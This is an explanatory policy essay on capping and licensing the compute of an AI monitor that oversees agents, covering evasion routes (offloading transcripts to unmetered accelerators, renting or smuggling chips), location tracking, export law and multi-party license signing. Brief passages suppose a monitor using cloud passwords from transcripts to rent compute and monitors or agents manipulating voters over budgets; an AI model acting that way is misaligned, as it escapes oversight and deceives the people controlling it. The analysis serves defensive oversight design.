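For a compute limit, the most important gap is that another machine might be doing some of the computation. Gloria Z gives the example of an AI assistant that runs in a verified TEE but sends its prompts to Claude, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The attestation is accurate, but most of the computation happens elsewhere. A monitor could likewise send transcripts to the 64 rented accelerators and sign whatever verdicts came back, while its own meter recorded very little computation.

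The auditor could approve only software that cannot send transcripts out. The operator could still have the large cluster analyze the transcripts first and insert its conclusions into the text the monitor reads. Requiring the agents' machines to sign each transcript would prevent this only if the operator couldn't make those machines sign altered text. Even then, the operator could run the cluster as a separate, unofficial monitor, and the eight approved accelerators could not detect it.

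## Restricting the accelerators a monitor can add

The company could still get around the monitor's budget by connecting, renting or buying accelerators that the budget doesn't cover.

Researchers and lawmakers designed most of the available countermeasures to limit large training clusters or keep American chips out of China. A monitor poses a different problem because it uses very few chips and its auditor can usually visit them.

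### Connecting accelerators

Accelerators that train a large model together constantly exchange data over links much faster than an ordinary network. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit how many accelerators can exchange data this way.

The first is the fixed set, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in the same RAND report as offline licensing. It groups accelerators into a pod, and each chip exchanges data at high speed only with the others in the pod. Connections to anything outside are very slow. The chips test for unauthorized changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

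The other is an adjustable cap on how many other chips a chip can exchange data with, which doesn't tie it to a permanent group. Each chip checks another chip's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and refuses any partners beyond the cap. A regulator or other trusted authority can change the cap. If the authority lowers it, the chips cut back their connections the next time they check it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes a similar limit that the exporter could update to keep up with new training methods without waiting for new hardware.

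A cap on each chip's partners doesn't necessarily cap the size of the group. If every chip may have up to seven partners, a hundred chips can still be linked in a chain. Preventing this requires information about the whole network, which O'Gara and colleagues point out the hardware doesn't have. A server's main processor has information only about its own connections, and a switch has information only about the devices plugged into it. Management software does cover the whole network, but the operator runs it, and data centers mix equipment from suppliers with different tools.

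Encrypted links offer a way around this problem, because whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can join. For the example monitor, this could work as follows:

1. The key server checks each accelerator as it does before releasing the key to the weights, and then sends it a link key.
2. The accelerators encrypt everything they send each other with the link key. A ninth accelerator on the same cables receives only noise, and the others reject whatever it sends.
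3. When the auditor removes an accelerator from the allowlist, the server gives the rest a new key.

Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt data on its PCIe connection to the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues thought that NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between accelerators, would probably need them too. They expected that future chips might include them anyway, because encryption also stops someone from stealing a model's weights by tapping the link. Without such circuits, chips could check each other's identities at random moments, but this would probably be less secure.

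Broken chips are harder to replace in a fixed set than in a system with encrypted links, where the auditor only has to edit the list of keys. Accelerators in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can securely change which chips belong to a pod. A group of eight chips has fewer failures, but each one removes an eighth of the monitor's capacity.

An operator might also avoid the restricted links by sending data over PCIe to the server's main processor and from there to accelerators outside the group. That route is slower, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to slow it further. They also warn that an attacker could connect two supposedly separate groups by compromising a few chips rather than all of them. During training, each group can average its results before sharing them, so only the average has to pass through those chips.

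### What a slow link lets out

The slow connection around a fixed set of accelerators also limits how fast data can leave the set. The example monitor's weights take up 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. Copying them out would take about 36 hours at 1 megabit a second and about two minutes at 1 gigabit a second.

The monitor's verdicts are much smaller than the transcripts. A billion tokens of transcripts a day come to about 4 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. If the average transcript is 60,000 tokens long, that is about 17,000 transcripts, and a one-kilobyte verdict on each adds up to about 17 megabytes.

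| Limit on outgoing data | All the weights | One day's transcripts | One day's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits a second | 148 days | 37 days | 3.7 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 36 hours | 9 hours | 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | Less than a second |

A limit of 1 megabit a second gives the weights some protection, but someone could still send every transcript to a larger cluster. At 10 kilobits a second, the monitor could send its verdicts in time, but only about 3% of the transcripts could get out, or perhaps 10% if someone compressed them first. The limit has to apply only to outgoing data, because the monitor needs about 370 kilobits a second of incoming text on an ordinary day.

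A fixed set poorly limits how much text the company can monitor, no matter how slow the link is, because the work of reading transcripts is easy to divide among accelerators. One accelerator at its sustained speed processes about 25,000 tokens a second, which is less than 1 megabit a second of text. A ninth accelerator could therefore receive a share of the transcripts directly from the agents' machines, over a connection slower than most homes have, without exchanging data with the other eight.

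A fixed set of accelerators is more useful for limiting the size of the model. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, eight of them can hold at most 320 billion parameters as 16-bit numbers. The company would have to split a larger model between two sets, and the first set would have to send the second its intermediate results for every token. In a model of width 16,384, that is about 32 kilobytes per token. A 1-megabit-per-second link would carry the results for about four tokens a second, which is far too slow to be useful, but a 1-gigabit-per-second link would carry them for nearly 4,000.

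It also makes training across several sets harder, though this advantage is shrinking. In ordinary training, accelerators share their updates after every step, and for the example model each exchange could be as large as the weights. Newer methods let groups of accelerators train separately and combine their results only occasionally. If two sets did this once a day, the exchange would take about two minutes over a gigabit link and a day and a half over a megabit link. Compressing the updates would shorten the transfer over the slower link.

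O'Gara and colleagues based their warning about decentralized training on work from 2024, and the methods have had plenty of time to improve since. The researchers expected better methods to undermine limits on connections between chips more than they would undermine licensing or location checks. A compute budget should also remain effective, because a meter counts a chip's operations regardless of how fast its links are.

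### Renting accelerators

Renting is probably the easiest way to get more compute, because it takes minutes and leaves no new hardware for an auditor to find. Large cloud companies already set quotas on how many GPUs an account can run at once, mainly to manage capacity and limit fraud. The example company could ask its cloud provider to set its quota to zero and raise it only if the auditor agrees.

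That quota would apply only to one account at one provider. If ten providers each allowed the company eight accelerators, it could rent 80 without exceeding any of their limits, and no provider would know about the other rentals. A subsidiary or contractor could open more accounts. A quota covering all of them would require the providers to identify who controls each account and share a running total, which would reveal much about their customers' business.

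The US government has started to require some of this identification. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. Exporters must find out how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the government will presume the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

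The rule also covers two of the ways to get around an ordinary quota. Several sites count as one data center if they operate as a single pool, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting its capacity among them. Renting through a company from a permitted country also doesn't avoid the rule if that company is training models for a restricted one.

But the threshold is far too high to affect a monitor. It is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so it would take 750 of them to reach the threshold, and eight would reach about 1% of it. The rule also applies to the example company only if it has ties to a restricted country.

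A provider's or seller's customer checks can fail. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that Chinese-owned firms controlled at least two American companies that bought advanced chips. Nvidia classifies such purchases as American sales in its public filings, and some of these companies then leased or sold chips to others in Southeast Asia. The name on an account may therefore reveal little about who is using the chips.

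Limits on renting can also push customers elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, calls the rule real progress but imperfect. One gap is that it doesn't cover data centers inside the US, so Chinese companies might rent from Virginia instead of Malaysia. This could matter a lot, since ChinaTalk estimates that two-fifths of China's AI compute comes from the cloud. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate renting itself.

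The monitor might also try to rent accelerators without the operator's knowledge. The transcripts it reads may contain passwords to the company's cloud accounts, which it could use to rent them. A slow network link wouldn't prevent this, since a request to start a rented server takes only a few kilobytes. It would be safer to block the monitor from sending messages anywhere except to the systems that receive its verdicts.

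### Buying accelerators and tracking where they go

A chip registry would record the identity, owner and location of every accelerator, and sellers would update it with each sale. An auditor could then look up how many accelerators the company owns and ask to see each one. The auditor would also have to search for the company's subsidiaries. Chips the company bought before the registry existed would be missing. Gaming cards, which companies sometimes buy in bulk for AI work, would be missing too unless the registry covered them.

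Registries also become inaccurate if they aren't updated when accelerators change hands. An accelerator may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could sell it to someone else. Several groups have therefore proposed that chips regularly send proof of their location.

The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, as in attestation, and times the signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers a millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds can't have come from more than 400 kilometers away. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out China. With several landmarks, each reply time gives a circle around its landmark, and the chip must be in the area where the circles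 overlap.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that software could verify a chip's location on existing hardware at fairly low cost, and that a central registry would make this more useful. Timing a chip's replies is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, because an operator who delays a reply only makes the chip appear farther away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a chip's replies are too slow to rule out a forbidden location, a regulator could assume the chip is in one.

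Unusually fast replies are a bigger problem. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, so a server may estimate distance from typical delays instead of from the speed of light. An operator with a private fiber line could then make a distant chip look close. Attackers could also tamper with a landmark's clock, overload the landmarks with traffic, or distort the measurements the servers use to convert delay into distance. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many landmarks and many measurements. None of this would help if someone extracted the chip's secret key, because another chip in the right place could use the key to reply.

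Timing checks are of little use to the auditor of a single monitor. Moving an accelerator to a building 1 kilometer away changes the round-trip time by 10 microseconds, while ordinary internet delays vary by milliseconds. The check could show that an approved accelerator had left the country, but not that someone had moved it to a nearby building. It also wouldn't detect an unregistered accelerator, which would never receive a challenge.

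### Comparing ways to locate a chip

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared location checks in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise discussed the results with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only two of the five categories produced one:

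- Physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips, met all four criteria.
- Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing. Only signal timing met all four criteria.
- Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory management software all fell short on security, and some of them also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did in any of them. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine signal timing with a few inspections.

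That result does not seem to depend much on the numbers in the simulation, but it concerns chips scattered around the world. For eight accelerators in one building, an inspection visit would probably cost less than a network of landmark servers, and the inspector could also check for additional accelerators.

Feldgoise also acknowledged serious limitations. Location checks produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for a company with ties to China.

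### How many chips smugglers have moved

Interest in tracking comes from evidence that smugglers have evaded paper controls on a large scale. Tavenner cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much combined computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* gives an earlier estimate of about 140,000 for 2024 alone.

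The research institute Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, according to *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports Epoch's finding that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it.

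These estimates are uncertain because researchers have to work from the cases investigators have uncovered. Feldgoise said indictments and journalism had revealed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. If those schemes involved 50,000 chips, the true total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggled chips undetected, or 500,000 with 90% undetected.

In *Covert Compute*, written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, Kondi (2026) traced some of the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach China: university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion importer with a complicated ownership structure. Records of the first two routes show fairly little trade. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS tracked 56 chips worth $1.7 million through institutional purchases between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS also traced $13.4 million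 worth of GPUs through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, 450,000 chips would be worth roughly $14 billion, so such public records seem to capture only a tiny part of the trade.

Nvidia disagrees about the scale. The company said in October that the diversion found so far was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That may fairly describe the confirmed cases, but it doesn't address how many others there are.

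A company that wants a ninth accelerator for its monitor can usually buy one legally and not tell the auditor.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal to make location checks mandatory in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered the high-performance AI chips already subject to export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026.

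That version, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that every covered chip sent abroad has a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Signal timing is another option, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect.

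Exporters would also have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, including when they suspected tampering. The Commerce Department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the committee version gives the government much more time than the original did:

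| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If Congress enacted the March version in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2027, and stronger ones could take until the end of 2030.

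Rehman also argues that inspections should be random, because an operator can prepare for a visit on a known date. CNAS describes a case that supports this, in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An auditor who visits the example company on the first Monday of every month could likewise be fooled about a single accelerator.

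As of December 3, 2026, the act was not yet law but was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. People familiar with the negotiations said the act had changed very little, but the final text wasn't public. Eastland describes it as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because inventory software is one of the methods the CSET researchers judged not secure enough.

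### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, gave a different account to *MIT Technology Review* in November. He said when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. On its own, his account is weak evidence because he supports the act and was recalling a private conversation.

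But Nvidia's later actions make his account more believable. On November 30, the company announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips customers have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. It is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate when the largest chip designer plans to require it.

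Wide use by honest customers wouldn't show how well tracking works against customers who don't cooperate, such as a smuggler, who could disconnect the chips or tamper with the software. The industry association's word "untested" still seems fair in this respect.

### What the export rules mean for a monitor

The Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department's rule concern exported chips, not monitors. If the example company is in the United States and buys its accelerators there, neither requires anything of it. If it is abroad, its new accelerators might have to supply evidence that they had not been diverted to a restricted country, but the company could still add as many as it could legally buy.

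An auditor would therefore have to get similar controls by contract. The company could agree to buy accelerators only from sellers that report each sale to the auditor, to give the auditor its cloud bills, and to accept unannounced visits. These promises would be much easier to enforce against a company that wants to pass its audit than against one determined to cheat.

Infobae points out that the act would only help the government locate a diverted chip, not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor. The processor would have to verify the license before it could connect. Of the measures before Congress or planned, this bill comes closest to the compute licenses a monitor would need. If it covered chips sold in the United States as well as abroad, a ninth accelerator would need its own license, which the issuer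 could refuse to grant.

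## Deciding who issues and renews the budget

An issuer that can refuse to license a monitor's ninth accelerator can also refuse to renew the licenses for the other eight. It can expand the monitor by signing a larger license or shut it down by letting the current one expire. *Resourced Authority* points out that whoever holds the signing key governs the AI agent, so choosing who holds it is a governance decision as well as a technical one.

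Deciding who issues and renews licenses is especially hard for a monitor because giving it too much or too little compute does harm. Requiring more people to approve each license makes an oversized monitor less likely, but it also makes a license more likely to lapse while the agents are running.

### What each candidate stands to gain

The example company runs its own monitor, but it could also hire a security firm to run one. The firm, the company, the chipmaker or a government regulator could hold the signing key, and each would have reasons to misuse it:

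| Issuer | Why it might allow too much | Why it might allow too little |
|---|---|---|
| Security firm that operates the monitor | It charges by the amount of text it reads | It charges a flat fee and wants to save on chips |
| Company being monitored | It wants to watch its staff | It wants fewer alarms and fewer delays to its agents |
| Chipmaker | It sells more chips and avoids blame for refusing customers | It has a commercial dispute with the company |
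| Regulator | It wants the monitor to watch people on its behalf | It faces political pressure or has too few staff |

A limit is still useful if the company holds the key, because neither the monitor nor the agents can raise the cap as long as the key stays on a device they can't reach. But the limit doesn't protect the auditor against the company, which can sign any license it likes.

Petrie argues that chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because they might approve too many to avoid bad publicity. They could still use their existing servers to distribute licenses approved by someone else. Chipmakers also have a lot of money at stake in how governments restrict their products. Eastland reports Senator Jim Banks's claim that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill giving American buyers priority for AI chips. Banks is not a neutral source,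 but a chipmaker would very likely consider its own sales when deciding on licenses.

The chipmaker still has power over the limit even if it doesn't hold the license key. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the issuer's public key, and the chipmaker signs the firmware. The chipmaker could therefore release a version that trusts a different issuer or needs no license. So could someone who stole the firmware signing key, or an employee who slipped in a backdoor. If the auditor also has to sign the firmware, as Caliptra's double signature would allow, the chipmaker can't make this change alone.

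A regulator has no chips to sell, but it loses little if a monitor stops running, and it may act slowly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that regulators be able to revise compute limits quickly. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without full approval from Parliament. Even this faster process may be too slow for a monitor under attack, which might need a larger budget within the hour.

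The same paper separates setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, much as a tax system separates tax codes, payroll deductions and audits. For a monitor's budget, a regulator could set the maximum, other parties could sign the daily licenses, and an auditor could check the meters. Someone other than the signer could then notice a bad license. The auditor also has a conflict of interest, since the company pays its fees and could replace it with a more lenient one.

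### Sharing the signing key

Since every candidate has a conflict of interest, it makes sense to require several of them to agree. Petrie suggests having several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each license, mainly so that one leaked key wouldn't be enough to forge licenses.

The simplest way to do this is to store every signer's public key in the chip and have the chip count the valid signatures. Threshold signing achieves the same result with one public key by splitting the matching secret key into shares, so that any large enough group of people holding shares can produce a valid signature together.

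The secret can be split using a straight line. Let the secret be the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and give each of three signers a different point on the line. Any two signers can work out the line from their points, and therefore the secret. One point alone gives no information about the secret, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height.

Each signer uses its share of the key to compute a partial signature on the license. The signers never combine the shares themselves, because whoever did so would have the whole key. Two partial signatures combine into an ordinary signature, which the chip can check without new firmware. That signature doesn't show which two signers took part, so separate signatures would give an auditor a better record of who approved what.

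Suppose there are three signers, each is unavailable 1% of the time, and their absences are independent. If a license needs two of the three, renewal fails when at least two are away:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

If it needs all three, renewal fails when anyone is away:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

The same arithmetic works for theft. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each signer in a given year, again independently. The attacker can forge licenses after compromising as many signers as a license requires:

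| Signatures required | Chance that renewal fails | Failures with daily licenses | Yearly chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 1% | 3 or 4 a year | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 1 in 2,700 years | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 1 in 9 years | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 11 a year | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three signatures makes both forgery and failed renewal less likely than relying on a single signer. Requiring all three makes forgery about 300 times less likely than requiring two, but renewal fails about 100 times as often. That might be a good tradeoff for a smuggled chip, but 11 days a year without renewal would be terrible for a monitor unless the company also stopped its agents on those days.

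Signers can also refuse on purpose, which has the same effect as being unavailable. If a license needs *k* of *n* signatures, any *k* signers can raise the monitor's compute budget, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the monitor by refusing to sign. When two of three signatures are required, either action takes two signers, but when all three are required, any one signer can stop the monitor.

These figures assume the signers fail independently. If all three use the same cloud provider and it is down 0.5% of the time, renewal fails at least 0.5% of the time, more than 15 times the rate in the table. Signers can also share interests. If the company and its auditor are two of the signers, and the auditor does what the company wants, the company effectively controls the budget. It would be better to choose signers who would object to different abuses, such as a staff representative who doesn't want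 the monitor reading email and an insurer who would have to pay for an attack the monitor missed.

Eight accelerators with daily licenses need 2,920 licenses a year, so the signers would probably automate signing. An attacker who took over two of their servers could then sign licenses at will. A sensible compromise is to let two automated signatures renew the usual budget but require all three signers to approve an increase in person. The chip would have to enforce this, for instance by accepting licenses above the usual amount only if they carry a third signature. The emergency reserve could stay under the two-signature rule, so that one absent signer couldn't block it during an attack.

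### Turning a vote into a license

A handful of signers might still ignore the people the monitor affects. *Resourced Authority* describes a way for a larger group to decide how much computation a deployed AI agent gets. Before each period, verified people spend a special currency either to authorize the agent or to halt it. The agent has no currency and can't vote.

The scheme gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. It takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side, and squares the result:

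support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

If five people contribute 4 each to authorize the agent, their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. One person's contribution of 36 to halt it counts as 6² = 36. The supporters win even though the objector contributed more than all of them together, 36 against 20.

To start the agent, support must exceed opposition by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough to keep it running, so that it doesn't switch on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly. Support must also reach a minimum, which prevents a few people from authorizing the agent just because nobody else took part. The formula for the computation released is:

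released compute = *D* × min(ceiling, *f*(support − opposition))

*D* is 1 if the agent has passed these tests and an outside safety check, and 0 otherwise. The function *f* converts net support into computation and always increases with support. The issuer then signs a license that specifies the model, the resulting amount of computation, the period and any other conditions.

Outside safety evaluations set the ceiling, and no vote can raise it. Suppose each point of net support is worth 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the ceiling is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The five supporters' lead of 64 points would release 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the example monitor's daily budget. A sixth supporter would raise total support to 144 points and the lead to 108, releasing 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With a seventh, the votes would call for 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the ceiling would limit the release to 6.4 × 10¹⁹.

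*Resourced Authority* proposes that a flexHEG-style guarantee processor on the accelerator enforce the ceiling separately from the license. This is probably the most useful part of the scheme for a monitor, because someone who stole the license key, or persuaded every signer to misuse it, still couldn't exceed the ceiling. Whoever can change the ceiling would then hold the more important key, but would need to use it much less often and could keep it offline.

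The scheme is a mathematical model, and nobody has tried it on a real agent. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the outcome depends on how many people support each side and how strongly, not just on how much they could spend. The proof assumes that people know each other's preferences and that every contributor is a distinct, verified person. The second assumption matters a great deal because if the objector could pose as nine people contributing 4 each, the opposition would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324 and easily win.

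The model also excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For those agents, the safety ceiling has to take priority over any vote. The model suits agents that affect a clearly defined group of people and whose results someone can check afterward, such as an agent that allocates a city's resources. Hardware can attest how much computation an agent used, but a trusted person or institution has to decide whether the agent did harm.

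The researchers say the central open problem is that an agent could manipulate the voters. It could persuade people to support it, or build a reputation by behaving well before each vote. The researchers propose basing payments on verified results instead of opinion, which reduces the incentive to manipulate voters but doesn't solve the problem.

A monitor could manipulate voters even more easily, because it largely decides what they hear about the agents. It could raise more alarms just before a vote to get a larger budget. The agents could behave well until people voted to cut the monitor's budget.

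Voting fits a monitor poorly for other reasons. Employees who are tired of having their agents delayed would have a vote, but people outside the company whom the agents might harm would not. A missed attack may be impossible to undo, so some monitors are among the cases the model excludes.

The larger difference is that a monitor without computation leaves its agents unwatched. An ordinary agent that loses voters' support gets no computation and stops, which is usually safe. The formula for a monitor would therefore need a minimum budget as well as a maximum, with the vote deciding only the amount in between. Voters who wanted to shut down the monitor completely would also have to shut down the agents it monitors.

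*Resourced Authority* also mentions a stripped-down version, without most of the voting, that an AI lab could use as an internal checkpoint for a risky agent. This version would suit the example company, which could keep the separate ceiling and regular renewals and let its three signers decide the amount.

### Objections to remote control

Many people object to any system that lets an outsider stop a chip, no matter who holds the keys. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks". Citing unnamed American experts, the regulator claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely. It also mentioned American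 lawmakers' calls for chip tracking.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in August it published a broader argument against them. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia's GPUs are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a stolen switch could do enormous damage. Nvidia compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

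NVIDIA also points to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could decrypt messages with keys held in escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and people trusted it less because the government had access.

Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to say this. The US had allowed it to resume H20 sales to China about two weeks before the summons, and according to Tang it expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. But the security argument is good whatever the motive, and it applies to compute licenses too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection to an early version of the act, noting that the bill would have had the government assess kill switches and deliberate reductions in performance.

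There is little evidence that anyone has abused such a power. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, writes that there is no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia publicly acknowledging that it remotely disabled chips over an export violation. That isn't very reassuring, since a company might not acknowledge disabling chips, and few chips are known to have the feature.

One reply is to keep the issuer's powers narrow. The issuer of a monitor's licenses never needs to see a transcript, because a license key can only permit a chip to run. The Clipper Chip's escrowed keys, by contrast, could expose people's messages.

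However, narrow powers may not stay narrow. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes an optional tracking tool that could not disable a GPU. The tool appears to be Fleet Intelligence, which has since become compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that these providers' location data will be available for US government audits, though nothing suggests that the tool can now switch off their chips.

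Offline licenses remove the remote control in Nvidia's comparison. The chip has no remote stop command, so a hacker can't use one to shut it down. If the issuer refused to renew a 30-day license, the company would have up to a month to challenge the refusal or find another issuer. With a daily license it would have less than a day, so offline licensing only partly resolves this objection.

Open designs let outsiders look for backdoors. Petrie wants researchers with no ties to the chipmaker to attack the licensing firmware before anyone relies on it, because the chipmaker may prioritize low costs and few disruptions. Jacobs reports that Nvidia calls its tracking software open source and fully auditable. Publishing the source code doesn't prove that a particular chip contains only the published design, and a government that distrusts the manufacturer is unlikely to accept its assurance that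 the chip does.

Shared keys address the single point of failure, and limiting each key to fewer chips would help even more. Leaking a key that could license every GPU in the world would be a disaster, whereas a key for one company's monitor controls only eight accelerators. To let each customer store a different issuer's key, a chipmaker would have to change Petrie's design. Separate keys would resolve most of Nvidia's worry about MRI machines and radar, because the chips in that equipment would never need a license.

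Sharing keys across borders could also protect national sovereignty. If a French company's monitor depended on an American regulator, the US government could disable it during a trade dispute. If the signers were in France, the United States and a third country, and any two signatures were enough, no single government could do so. The chipmaker would still be a weak point, because its government might order it to release new firmware.

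### The legal questions

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposes a version of the US Chip Security Act under which nothing directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording doesn't clearly prohibit a kill switch, but it gives a regulator no mandate to license a monitor. The final text may differ from this June 2026 version.

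The issuer's authority, like the limits on adding accelerators, would therefore have to come from a contract. The contract should state when a signer may refuse to renew the budget, how much warning the signer must give, and how the company can appeal. *Resourced Authority* recommends halting an agent by pausing it for review rather than shutting it down instantly. Similarly, a signer who suspected that a monitor was being misused could cut its budget to the minimum needed to watch the agents during an investigation.

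The contract would also have to specify who pays when something goes wrong. If an agent attacks another company while the monitor has no license, the victim might blame the signer who refused to renew it. If the monitor reads private email, employees might blame the signers who approved its budget. *Resourced Authority* proposes that the agent's deployer post a bond, which it would lose if the agent does verified harm. In return, the deployer's liability would be capped at the bond as long as the agent stayed within its authorized limits. A contract alone couldn't take away an outside victim's right to sue, so the cap would probably need legislation.

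A court might also order someone to sign. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes a 2016 dispute in which Apple challenged the FBI's demand for access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the case, so it remains unclear whether the US government can compel a company to help in this way. A similar order could require a signer to authorize a larger monitor for surveillance, or a chipmaker to sign firmware that ignores the limit. An order to one signer wouldn't be enough under a two-of-three rule, but an order to the chipmaker might be.

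Privacy law also raises questions about what the issuer may collect. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would check how companies use their chips, why anyone should trust those checkers, and whether the information would expose personal data or trade secrets. They want on-chip mechanisms to report only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, rather than the training data. Device IDs and meter readings should be enough for a monitor's licenses. Petrie would also let the issuer ask about the owner, the location and the purpose of the work. The purpose matters most for a monitor, but the issuer would have to take the company's word for it or get evidence from the auditor.

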